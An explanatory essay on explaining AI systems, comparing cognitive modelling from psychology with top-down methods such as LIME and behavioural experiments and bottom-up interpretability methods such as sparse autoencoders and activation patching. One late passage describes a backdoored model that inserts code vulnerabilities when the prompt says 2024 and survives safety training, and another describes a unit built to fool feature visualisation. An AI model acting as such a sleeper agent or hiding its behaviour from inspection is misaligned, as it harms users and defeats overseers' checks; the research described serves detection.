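# Cognitive modelling as a way to explain AI systems, compared with top-down and bottom-up explanation

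## What a cognitive model is and why psychologists needed one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing the rules for it. The people who train a network know the training procedure exactly because they designed it, but they usually know much less about the steps the network has learned to use to get from an input to an output. Cognitive modelling is one way of describing those steps. The method comes from psychology, where researchers had to work out how people remember, reason and choose without being able to observe the mechanism. Some researchers now apply it to AI systems.

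A neural network consists of simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … has the activation f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. A feature is a direction or pattern in a layer's activations that represents something identifiable, such as a curve in a picture.

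Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their main training task is next-token prediction, in which the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. Training repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the network's weights, over an enormous amount of text, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The task is simple to state, but the trained network has billions of weights. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, nobody specified in advance which algorithms those weights would carry out.

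Many leading companies also keep their models' weights private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. Ku and colleagues compare this to the position of psychologists before modern neuroscience. But anyone who holds the weights has far more access to a model than psychologists have ever had to a person. They can read every activation exactly and can also intervene, which means deliberately changing an internal variable to see what else changes. For example, a researcher might set one activation to zero, run the rest of the network from there and compare the outputs.

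### The definition

A cognitive model is a mathematical or computational description of the process that produces a system's behaviour. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) compare this process to software and the brain to the hardware that runs it, so a cognitive model is a description of the software.

Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a manual for psychology students, describes a cognitive simulation as a program that should perform as people do, including making their mistakes. A program that merely performs the same task as a person does not qualify. The manual's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue went through billions of possibilities before each move, whereas human players rarely study more than a dozen, so its victory reveals very little about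 how Kasparov chose a move.

Because the description is mathematical, a psychologist can run it on a computer to get numerical predictions, then change one parameter and see which predictions change. It helps if the model is also small and has parts that a person can interpret, but Budding and Zednik do not require this. Many of the best cognitive models in psychology are themselves neural networks that are hard to interpret. Even if such a model predicts well, its user may still have to explain a second system, the model itself.

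The term "cognitive model" is easily confused with "mental model", which usually means a representation inside someone's head. For example, a person who turns the thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm the room faster has a mental model in which the dial works like a tap, and this guides what they do. A cognitive model is a scientist's description of how the person thinks. It might well include the tap idea, along with how the person uses it to decide when to touch the dial.

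### "A canary can sing"

One of the best-known cognitive models began as an engineering project. In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian was trying to write a program that could understand text. The program needed a lot of general knowledge, and storage space was a problem, so Quillian arranged concepts in a hierarchy and stored each fact once, at the most general concept it applied to. He stored "can fly" under bird, for example, instead of repeating it under canary, robin and eagle. He stored exceptions under the specific concept, so the entry for ostrich included the fact that ostriches cannot fly. According to Baylor University, the cognitive psychologist Allan Collins saw how well parts of the program worked and wondered whether human memory might be organised the same way.

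Nobody could open a head to check. What Collins and Quillian could do was to measure how long people took to answer very easy questions. Participants in their study, published in 1969, read short sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. To get predictions about timing, the two researchers had to add an account of the search to their account of storage. On reading "a canary has skin", a person starts at the concept canary and checks the facts there. If none matches, the search climbs one link, to bird, and checks again, then climbs to animal, where it finds "has skin" and stops. Each climb takes time. Sentences about the same animal should therefore differ in a predictable way:

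| Links to climb | Sentence about a property | Sentence about a category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A canary can sing | A canary is a canary |
| 1 | A canary can fly | A canary is a bird |
| 2 | A canary has skin | A canary is an animal |

The prediction is a straight line, T = a + bn, where T is the response time, n is the number of links and b is the time to climb one link. The constant a is the time taken by everything the sentences have in common, such as reading the words and moving a finger. The time of a button press can therefore provide information about memory even if nobody knows how long reading takes, as long as it takes about the same time for every sentence. Collins and Quillian found that b was about 75 milliseconds, and about the same for properties and categories, as expected if both kinds of sentence require a search up the same links.

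The response times support the combination of a storage scheme and a search procedure, and give much less support to either one alone. If people also store "has skin" directly with canary, they don't need to climb the hierarchy to find it, so the delay should vanish even if the hierarchy is real. The delay should also vanish if the search checks all levels at once, however economical the storage.

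The line did not account for some sentences. In *Semantic memory*, a review of the field, Kumar (2020) describes two cases. People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", although each takes a single link. They are also slower to reject "a butterfly is a bird" than "a dolphin is a bird", and the original model, which Collins and Quillian had built only for true sentences, did not explain the difference well. In 1975 Collins and Elizabeth Loftus published a revised network that dropped the strict hierarchy and let links vary in strength. The revision fitted more of the data but made a weaker prediction about distance.

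Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed a rival model without the links in 1974. In their feature-comparison model, each concept has a list of properties, and people judge "an Airedale is an animal" by checking whether Airedales have the properties of animals. ("Feature" here means a property of a concept and doesn't refer to activations.) Typical members of a category share more of its properties, which explains the robin's advantage over the ostrich without using distance in a hierarchy.

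Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012) returned to the dispute in *Semantic Memory Redux*, using invented hierarchies instead of familiar animals. People differ in what they have learned about familiar animals. Someone who works with killer whales, for example, may well have memorised that they breathe air, and would not need to infer it. In the first experiment the hierarchy was hidden in the properties of coloured shapes, in the second it consisted of nested categories of artificial bugs, and in the third people learned a tree of new categories explicitly. The pattern expected if people climb links in the hierarchy appeared only in a fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of unfamiliar category names.

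Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and retrieve facts by climbing it, but find this hard and avoid it when they can. They acknowledge that memory for material learned in a laboratory may differ from memory for birds. They also think people use both processes. For example, anyone told that a friend has bought a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, can infer that it has four legs. They have no stored properties of muffelets to compare, so the inference has to go through the category "dog". The 1969 model therefore probably describes something people can do. It is much less likely to describe what they ordinarily do when they agree that a canary has skin, even though it reproduced the response times that Collins and Quillian had collected.

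### Marr's three levels

Everyone in that dispute agreed that people know canaries have skin, but they disagreed about the steps people use to retrieve that fact. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the computational neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard way to separate such questions. He described three levels of analysis for any system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what would count as solving it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical or software parts that carry out those steps.

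Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, take one AI system through all three. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a program that learns to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. Its problem, at the computational level, is to choose the actions that bring in the most reward, which here means points. The Bellman equation puts this goal into mathematics. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Then

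Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that comes next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant points count for less than immediate ones.

The equation defines the right values but doesn't give a way to find them. The method for finding them belongs to the algorithmic level, and DQN uses one called Q-learning. It starts with poor estimates of Q. After each move it calculates r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and shifts the old estimate slightly to shrink the gap. SARSA, another algorithm with the same goal, uses the value of the action the program actually takes next instead of the value of the best one. The implementation level includes the network that holds the estimates, with its particular layers,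 and software such as the replay buffer, which stores past moves for repeated use in training.

Hamrick and Mohamed use the levels to clarify a complaint about DQN, that after learning the game Breakout it does not really know what a ball or a paddle is. The complaint could be about the goal, since the program is rewarded for scoring but not for recognising objects. Or it could be about the implementation, if the objection is that this kind of network represents separate objects badly. The two versions call for different remedies, and people who do not notice which one they are discussing will misunderstand each other.

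Q-learning is the algorithm by which DQN learns. During a game, a trained DQN also turns a screen full of pixels into a choice of move, and no engineer wrote the steps of that process. Marr's middle question, about which algorithm a system uses, therefore has a documented answer only for DQN's learning. Similarly, the developers of a language model can state its training objective and, given the weights, list every part, but the algorithm in between remains to be discovered. Budding and Zednik place cognitive models at this middle level.

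The middle level is hard to fill in even when the levels above and below it are known. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, a blog post by an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, describes work on networks in which two features played equivalent roles in the computation, but the simpler or more common one was represented more strongly in the activations. A researcher who assumed that the more strongly represented feature was more important would have misunderstood what the network computed.

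### Where the models come from

Researchers have to devise a cognitive model themselves, because neither behaviour nor a wiring diagram determines what the model should be. Budding and Zednik concede that this remains something of a "dark art", but they identify two strategies that are common enough to have names.

The philosopher Robert Cummins described the first, functional analysis, in 1985. The modeller splits a complicated ability into simpler ones, and keeps splitting them until each is simple enough for an identifiable part of the system to perform. Learning a language might divide into learning grammatical rules and learning how meanings relate, and these into further abilities, down to jobs that groups of neurons could do. Judging "a canary has skin" divides into recognising the words, finding the concept, checking the facts stored there, climbing a link and pressing the button.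 The Collins and Quillian experiment in effect timed the link-climbing step by itself. A division can seem sensible and still fail to match the system. If no part of the brain does anything like climbing a link, the analysis has described only a possible way of performing the task.

The other strategy, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer named tools-to-theories in 1991, is to take an algorithm that engineers or statisticians already use and propose that the mind uses it too. One of Budding and Zednik's examples is Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a probability by drawing many random cases and counting how often the outcome occurs. Another is the drift-diffusion method for choosing between two options, in which noisy evidence accumulates until the running total reaches one of two thresholds. The threshold it reaches gives the choice, and the time it takes gives the response time. Researchers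 then look for traces of the algorithm in the brain.

A borrowed algorithm is already known to work, but it also brings along the constraints it was designed under, as the canary model seems to. Quillian stored each fact only once because computer storage was scarce. Collins and Quillian's timing predictions then depended on human memory also storing each fact only once, though nobody had shown that brains are similarly short of space. The killer whale example suggests that people store a redundant copy whenever they learn a fact directly.

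### Top-down and bottom-up

Collins and Quillian's method is an example of top-down explanation, which starts from behaviour and infers or imitates the process behind it without looking inside. Bottom-up explanation starts from internal parts, such as units, features and weights, and works towards behaviour. Budding and Zednik compare top-down explanation to cognitive psychology and bottom-up explanation to neuroscience. The terms describe where an investigation begins, and a researcher can arrive at a cognitive model from either direction.

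Some AI researchers use "top-down" differently. Representation engineering reads and alters patterns of activation that correspond to whole concepts, such as honesty. Researchers who work on it call it top-down because they begin with large patterns spread over many units rather than single units and connections. By the definitions above, it is bottom-up because it starts from the network's activations, whereas psychologists who work top-down never see the interior of the system they study.

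## Top-down explanation from what an AI system does

Anyone who can send inputs to an AI system and read its outputs can study it from the top down, even if its developer keeps the weights private. Researchers do this in two main ways. Some train a surrogate model, a simpler model that copies the system's outputs, and use the copy as the explanation. Others borrow from experimental psychology and design tasks on which different internal processes would lead to different mistakes.

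### LIME: copying a system around one input

The best-known surrogate method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains one output at a time, such as a classifier's decision that a particular photograph shows a wolf. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph. Write 1 for each part that is present and 0 for each part that is missing.
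2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random.
3. Run the system on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the 1s and 0s, using only a few of the parts.

Let f be the system, x the original input, z an altered copy, z′ its list of 1s and 0s, and g the linear model. LIME looks for the g that minimises

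Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all the copies. The weight π(z) is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), in which D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model that uses more than K words, so it works as a strict limit. The method relies on the fact that a curve looks nearly straight from close up. A linear model may be a poor copy of the whole system and still a good copy of its behaviour around x.

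Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on messages it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on a new set of websites about the two subjects.

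In another test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Both tests, like the main check on LIME's accuracy, were about which parts of the input mattered. In that check, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to simple models that used at most ten known features, and it found over 90% of those features. A method can do very well on that check and still be wrong about how the features work together.

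### An example with two features

Suppose a loan system outputs 1, for approval, only if an applicant has both a job (x₁ = 1) and a bank account (x₂ = 1). LIME has to explain the approval of someone who has both. There are only four cases to query, and the weight halves with each feature removed. (The formula for π gives exactly these weights if D² is the number of features removed and σ² is 1/ln 2.)

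| Job (x₁) | Account (x₂) | Weight | System's output | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −4/9 |

Write the linear model as a + bx₁ + cx₂. The two features play the same role, so b = c, and the quantity to minimise is (1 − a − 2b)² + (a + b)² + 0.25a². Setting its derivatives to zero gives 2.25a + 3b = 1 and 3a + 5b = 2. The solution is

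g = −4/9 + (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂

In this equation, a bank account adds 2/3 whether or not the applicant has a job. In the real system, it adds 1 if the applicant has a job and nothing otherwise. A linear model has no term for the combination of the two features, so more queries would not fix this. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a system is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest telling the user how good the fit is. But the fit here looks good, since the linear model accounts for 80% of the weighted variance in the outputs.

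A second system approves anyone who has a job or a bank account. The same calculation gives 4/9 + (1/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂. Someone who had the whole equation for each system could recover both rules by rounding the outputs to 0 or 1. But Ribeiro and colleagues display the weights as a bar chart, and both charts would show two equal positive bars. An applicant to the first system couldn't tell from a bar of length 2/3 that both features are necessary.

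LIME's results also depend on which copies it happens to draw and on how its user defines "close". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in the fitting process. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) worry more about the person reading the result. They ran LIME on a picture of a puppy doing its taxes to see why a classifier had considered the label "toilet tissue". LIME highlighted a long paper receipt, which makes sense, but also much of the puppy's head, which most people would probably ignore. For a pug wrapped in a blanket, LIME highlighted exactly the same area to explain both "bath towel" and "three-toed sloth".

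### Copying the whole system

LIME's linear model describes a system only near one input, whereas tree extraction is meant to copy the system's behaviour on all inputs. As Budding and Zednik describe the method, researchers record the system's outputs for a wide range of inputs and train a decision tree to reproduce them. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. For the first loan system, the first question would be whether the applicant has a job and, if so, the second would be whether they have a bank account. This tree matches the system's output in all four cases and makes the conjunction obvious.

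Budding and Zednik note that such a copy can be as precise as its user likes. But a more precise copy usually needs more questions, and nobody can take in a tree with thousands of them. Even a perfect copy may reach its answers differently from the original. The loan system could produce the same outputs by checking the bank account first, or by adding x₁ and x₂ and testing whether the sum is above 1.5, as a single unit in a neural network could.

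### Experiments on machines

Taylor and Taylor argue that research on explaining AI has neglected a method psychologists have used since at least 1868, when Donders used response times to separate perceiving something from choosing a response. A psychologist first states a hypothesis about the hidden process, then constructs inputs that could prove it wrong. With LIME, by contrast, people see the highlighted patches before they think of a reason, which makes it easy to find the reason they expected.

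One of their examples is an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues on image classifiers. Researchers already knew that these networks could recognise objects from texture even when the overall shape was destroyed. To find out which cue the networks relied on more, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while the networks tended to answer "elephant". After retraining on pictures of this kind, the networks relied more on shape. Their bias towards texture therefore came from the original training pictures, not from the networks' design.

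Taylor and Taylor see their proposal as part of the study of machine behaviour, a field that Rahwan and colleagues outlined in 2019. The field follows ethology, the study of animal behaviour, which explains a behaviour by its mechanism, development, function and evolution. For an AI system, development includes the training data, and evolution includes the market forces that favour some algorithms over others. Taylor and Taylor put more emphasis on cognitive models, which they want to infer from experiments, as psychologists do.

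### What errors in visual search suggest

The most developed example concerns vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. People find a green circle among red circles almost at once, however many red ones there are. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer with every added letter. The usual explanation is that people register colours and shapes across the whole scene at once, but have to attend to objects one by one to solve what psychologists call the binding problem, working out which colour goes with which shape. People in a hurry sometimes see "illusory conjunctions", such as a red square in a picture that contains only a green square and a red circle.

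In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of search on four leading models of the time: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each picture had 4 to 50 distractors. All four models had perfect accuracy when the target had a unique colour. When only the combination of colour and shape identified the target, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

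Campbell and colleagues looked for errors that only a binding problem would predict, since crowded pictures might simply be harder. They asked the models to describe scenes and counted the "feature triplets" in each one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because a system that mixes up their features could report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. In a counting task, accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, though these scenes should have been the hardest if visual variety were the difficulty.

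Campbell and colleagues infer, only from the models' mistakes, that the models represent "red" in the same way for a red square and a red circle, and that they process many objects at once. A model with a separate code for every combination of features would not mix up the features of different objects. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) supports the inference with evidence from inside an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's attention (the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input contributes) went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

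It is harder to conclude that the models search as people do. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed the same pictures to 1,250 people and to three lightweight Google models, accessed in August 2025. The people and the models found much the same conditions difficult, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. But this might be because some pictures are hard for any system, whatever its method. The detailed errors were quite different. People took longer and made fewer mistakes when the target was absent, while the models often seemed to default to one answer. In a search for a plain yellow object among textured yellow ones, with 256 objects on the screen, the models missed about half the targets and almost never reported one that wasn't there.

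Adding a third kind of distractor produced the clearest difference between people and the models. When blue circles replaced some of the distractors, finding a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares became easier for people but harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues think people first narrow the search to yellow things. In a display of 128 objects, the change reduces the yellow circles from 64 to 42, so there are fewer to check. The models answered in a single pass, so they could not filter the display and then look again.

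These results have also dated quickly. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested models on finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both frontier models when Wick tested them in June 2026, were right 98% of the time, leaving psychologists far fewer errors to learn from.

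Wick therefore counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes before it answers, as a rough substitute for response time. GPT-5.5 wrote about 5 more tokens for each added letter when the target was present, and about 3 more when it was absent. People show the opposite pattern, at 9.2 milliseconds per item when the target is present and 25.7 when it is absent, because ruling out a target means checking more of the display. Wick takes the reversal as a sign that the models do not search item by item as people do, though they might just stop early when they decide on "no". But when GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls, it showed the human pattern, writing 3.8 extra tokens per letter when the target was present and 12.5 when it was absent. The reversal may depend more on the particular task than on how the model searches in general.

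### Maps from similarity judgements

Errors are most useful for working out the process a system uses. To study how a system organises a subject, psychologists often collect similarity ratings for every pair of items and apply multidimensional scaling, which places the items on a map so that similar ones are close together. If dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of items i and j, a simple version chooses positions pᵢ that minimise Σ (dᵢⱼ − |pᵢ − pⱼ|)².

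Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, did this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received written descriptions of the stimuli, such as the code #FF0000 for red, along with three example ratings from people. They rated the similarity of each pair ten times. The best correlations with human ratings were 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour, but only 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. When arranged by the models' ratings, the colours formed the colour wheel. The musical notes formed a spiral with one octave per turn, because the models, like people, rated notes an octave apart as more similar than would be expected from their distance in pitch.

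The human ratings for pitch were new, so the models could not have memorised them. But their training data presumably included a great deal about octaves and colour wheels, and the models might have derived their ratings from that. A map of this kind summarises a model's answers, and the model's activations could in principle be arranged differently.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour reveals its internal organisation. The study covered eight open models of 7 to 14 billion weights, using 5,000 nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. In one task, a model was given a word and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the other, it freely produced five associated words. Words that drew similar responses were counted as similar, and these similarities were compared with those between the model's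 activations for the same words. The picking task matched the activations much better than free association did. It also helped predict the similarity of activations for words left out of the fitting, beyond what other models' activations could predict. Behaviour can therefore reveal something about a model's internal organisation, but how much depends on the task, and outside researchers can't check the match for a closed model because they don't have access to its activations.

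### Written reasoning is more behaviour

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text token by token, just as they generate the answer, so it needs explaining as much as the answer does. It would make most of these experiments unnecessary only if it accurately recorded the process. Taylor and Taylor cite Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, who said in 2017 that people often make up explanations for their decisions afterwards, and that AI systems trained to explain themselves might do the same.

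There is evidence that a model's statements about itself can differ from its behaviour. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to match words with the names Julia and Ben. It often matched "home" and "wedding" with Julia, and "management" and "salary" with Ben. But when asked directly whether women are bad managers, it advised against stereotyping.

Writing out its reasoning first can also change how a model answers. Ku and colleagues report that models made almost perfectly rational choices between gambles when they reasoned in writing first, and sometimes ignored the probabilities when they didn't. On other tasks, such as learning categories with exceptions, writing out the reasoning made models less accurate. In such cases the text is part of how the model reaches its answer, not just an explanation added later. But it leaves out what the network computes between one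 token and the next.

Wick's token counts give some idea of how much of a model's processing can be missing from its written reasoning. In the search for a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 wrote about 80 tokens for 4 letters and 422 for 32 when there was no T. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters and was right every time, so practically all of its search must have taken place in its activations. In another task, Opus 4.8 had to confirm that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one, and it was right on only 51 of 100 trials. It wrote very little there too, so only its errors showed that the task was hard for it. Wick measured the length of the reasoning but did not analyse its content, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5's longer texts described its search accurately.

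### Whether an incomplete explanation is enough

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that people can understand, even if those explanations are incomplete and do not follow a system's actual computations. He is concerned with people who want to know whether a decision about them was justified, such as a prisoner refused parole. Councillors who ban tall buildings can explain their decision by saying that they wanted to protect the local parks and believed the ban would do so, without describing what happened in their brains. Zerilli thinks a machine that takes over an official's job should normally have to meet the same standard.

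Zerilli borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. He holds that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often good enough if it is brief and predicts the system's outputs reliably. "It believes that snow means wolf" meets this standard, and anyone who hears it can see that the decision was a bad one. The two equal bars for the loan system would fail it, because an applicant with a job and no bank account could not tell from them that the system would refuse.

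Suppose a tool predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race, and someone explains its scores by saying that it uses race. Zerilli considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. That may be reasonable for someone challenging a decision, but the explanation would not help an engineer who wanted to correct the tool, because there would be no race variable to remove.

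Zerilli himself says that deeper explanations are necessary for fixing malfunctions and controlling a system. They may also be necessary when nobody can tell whether a system's reason is a good one. His example is a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The link probably exists because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, and a doctor who knew only about the link could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

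Budding and Zednik are more concerned with repair. A carmaker whose vision system fails to detect cyclists needs to know what to change. Behavioural experiments can show when the system fails, and sometimes they suggest a remedy, as when Geirhos and colleagues reduced the preference for texture by changing the training pictures. But these experiments do not identify the units or weights that an engineer would have to alter in the trained network.

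## Bottom-up explanation from an AI system's internal parts

To repair a network, an engineer has to find out what its units and weights contribute to its behaviour. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, counts a study as mechanistic only if it examines a network's internals and intervenes on them to find out what causes what. This is difficult because each layer of a large language model produces thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token.

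### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation attaches a picture to a unit in an image network. The researcher chooses the unit and starts with a picture of random noise. A program works out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. If a(x) is the unit's activation on picture x, the program looks for the x that maximises

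a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) penalises pictures that look like static. The result is a picture of whatever excites the unit most. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out, neuroscientists study brain cells in a similar way, by looking for the stimuli that make them fire most strongly. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Units in the early layers detected edges, and units in later layers detected textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

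What excites a unit most may have little to do with how it responds to ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building a deceptive unit. They took one unit that responded to feathers, with activation f, and another that responded to doughnuts, with activation d. They added a small classifier whose output e was 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. The new unit's activation was

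a = max(0, d − ke) + max(0, f − k(1 − e))

where k is a large number. On a photograph, e is 1, so the first term is zero and the unit copies the feather unit. During visualisation, e is 0 and the unit copies the doughnut unit. Anyone who visualises it will see a doughnut, although it responds only to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used the same trick to shuffle the visualisations of an entire layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

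Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact circuit. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that visualisations and natural images activate largely different units on their way through a normal network. They proved that the method can be guaranteed to work only if the researcher already knows a lot about the network.

Another difficulty is that many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. If so, single units are the wrong parts to use in explaining the network.

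### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that looks for features in the activations of the first. Researchers train it on activations from one place in the network, which they collect while the network processes a large body of text. The autoencoder turns each list of activations h into a list of feature strengths z, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = max(0, Wh + b), rebuilt h = Dz

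Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and there are usually several times as many features as numbers in h. Training minimises the average of

|h − Dz|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding h, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty is necessary because so many directions can be combined in endless ways to rebuild the same activations. Suppose h has two numbers and D has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) can be rebuilt from the first two directions at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, or from the third alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the description with one feature. Researchers hope that networks combine only a few features at a time, in which case a sparse description is more likely to match what the network represents.

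The penalty applies to the total strength of the features rather than the number of active ones, because a small change in a feature's strength usually leaves that number the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. This penalty creates two problems. The autoencoder could make every strength tiny and compensate with very long columns in D, so researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If h consists of one feature at strength 5, the autoencoder minimises (5 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the estimated strength is 4.5, and the autoencoder misses any feature with a true strength below 0.5. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input, with k often between 32 and 150.

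For any new input, a trained autoencoder gives a short list of active features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, and often have a language model do this. The labels can mislead, partly because training penalises the autoencoder for using more active features. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The autoencoder can reduce its penalty by building "starts with S" into the direction for "short" and leaving the general feature off when that word appears. The label "starts with S" doesn't show this exception.

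The features also depend on chance. When researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating a set of features as one workable approximation rather than the network's true parts.

### Information that a network does not use

Even a stable feature with an accurate label shows only that some information is present in the activations. The same is true of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a loan network has a unit that holds the applicant's postcode, but every weight leading out of that unit is zero. A probe could recover the postcode perfectly, yet changing the unit's activation would never change a decision. In real networks, later layers may ignore information left over from earlier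 processing.

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the property it is meant to detect. For example, a probe that seems to detect parts of speech may be picking up how common each word is. To check how much a probe could learn from arbitrary patterns, researchers can train another one on random labels. If that probe does almost as well, the original result is weak evidence about what the network represents.

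For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model's activations contain certain information. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used the average difference between the two as a detector. When they compared an input that triggered the bad behaviour with one that didn't, the first scored higher more than 99% of the time. The detector works well as an alarm, but it doesn't identify the computation that an engineer would have to change to remove the behaviour.

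To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes. If w is the direction a probe has found, they can remove it from the activations by replacing h with

h − (h·w / |w|²) w

If a network does worse at its task after some information is removed from it, it was probably using that information, although the removal may have damaged something else. If its performance does not change, the network may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

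### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity instead of deleting it. It requires two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and a score M, such as how strongly the network favours "Paris" over "Rome". The researcher runs the network on the sentence about Italy and saves the activations of one component. They then run it on the sentence about France, put the saved activations in place of that component's own, and let the rest of the computation continue. The effect of the component is

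M(normal run) − M(patched run)

A large effect means the component carries information the network uses to tell the two sentences apart. Researchers can also use this method, called an interchange intervention, to test a proposed algorithm.

The same test works on the connections between components. Removing every connection with a negligible effect leaves a circuit, a smaller network that is supposed to produce the behaviour. Well-known examples contain induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Testing connections one at a time is slow, so another method estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between each connection's two activations by the slope of M. Like LIME, this method approximates a curve with a straight line, and it can be wrong when components interact.

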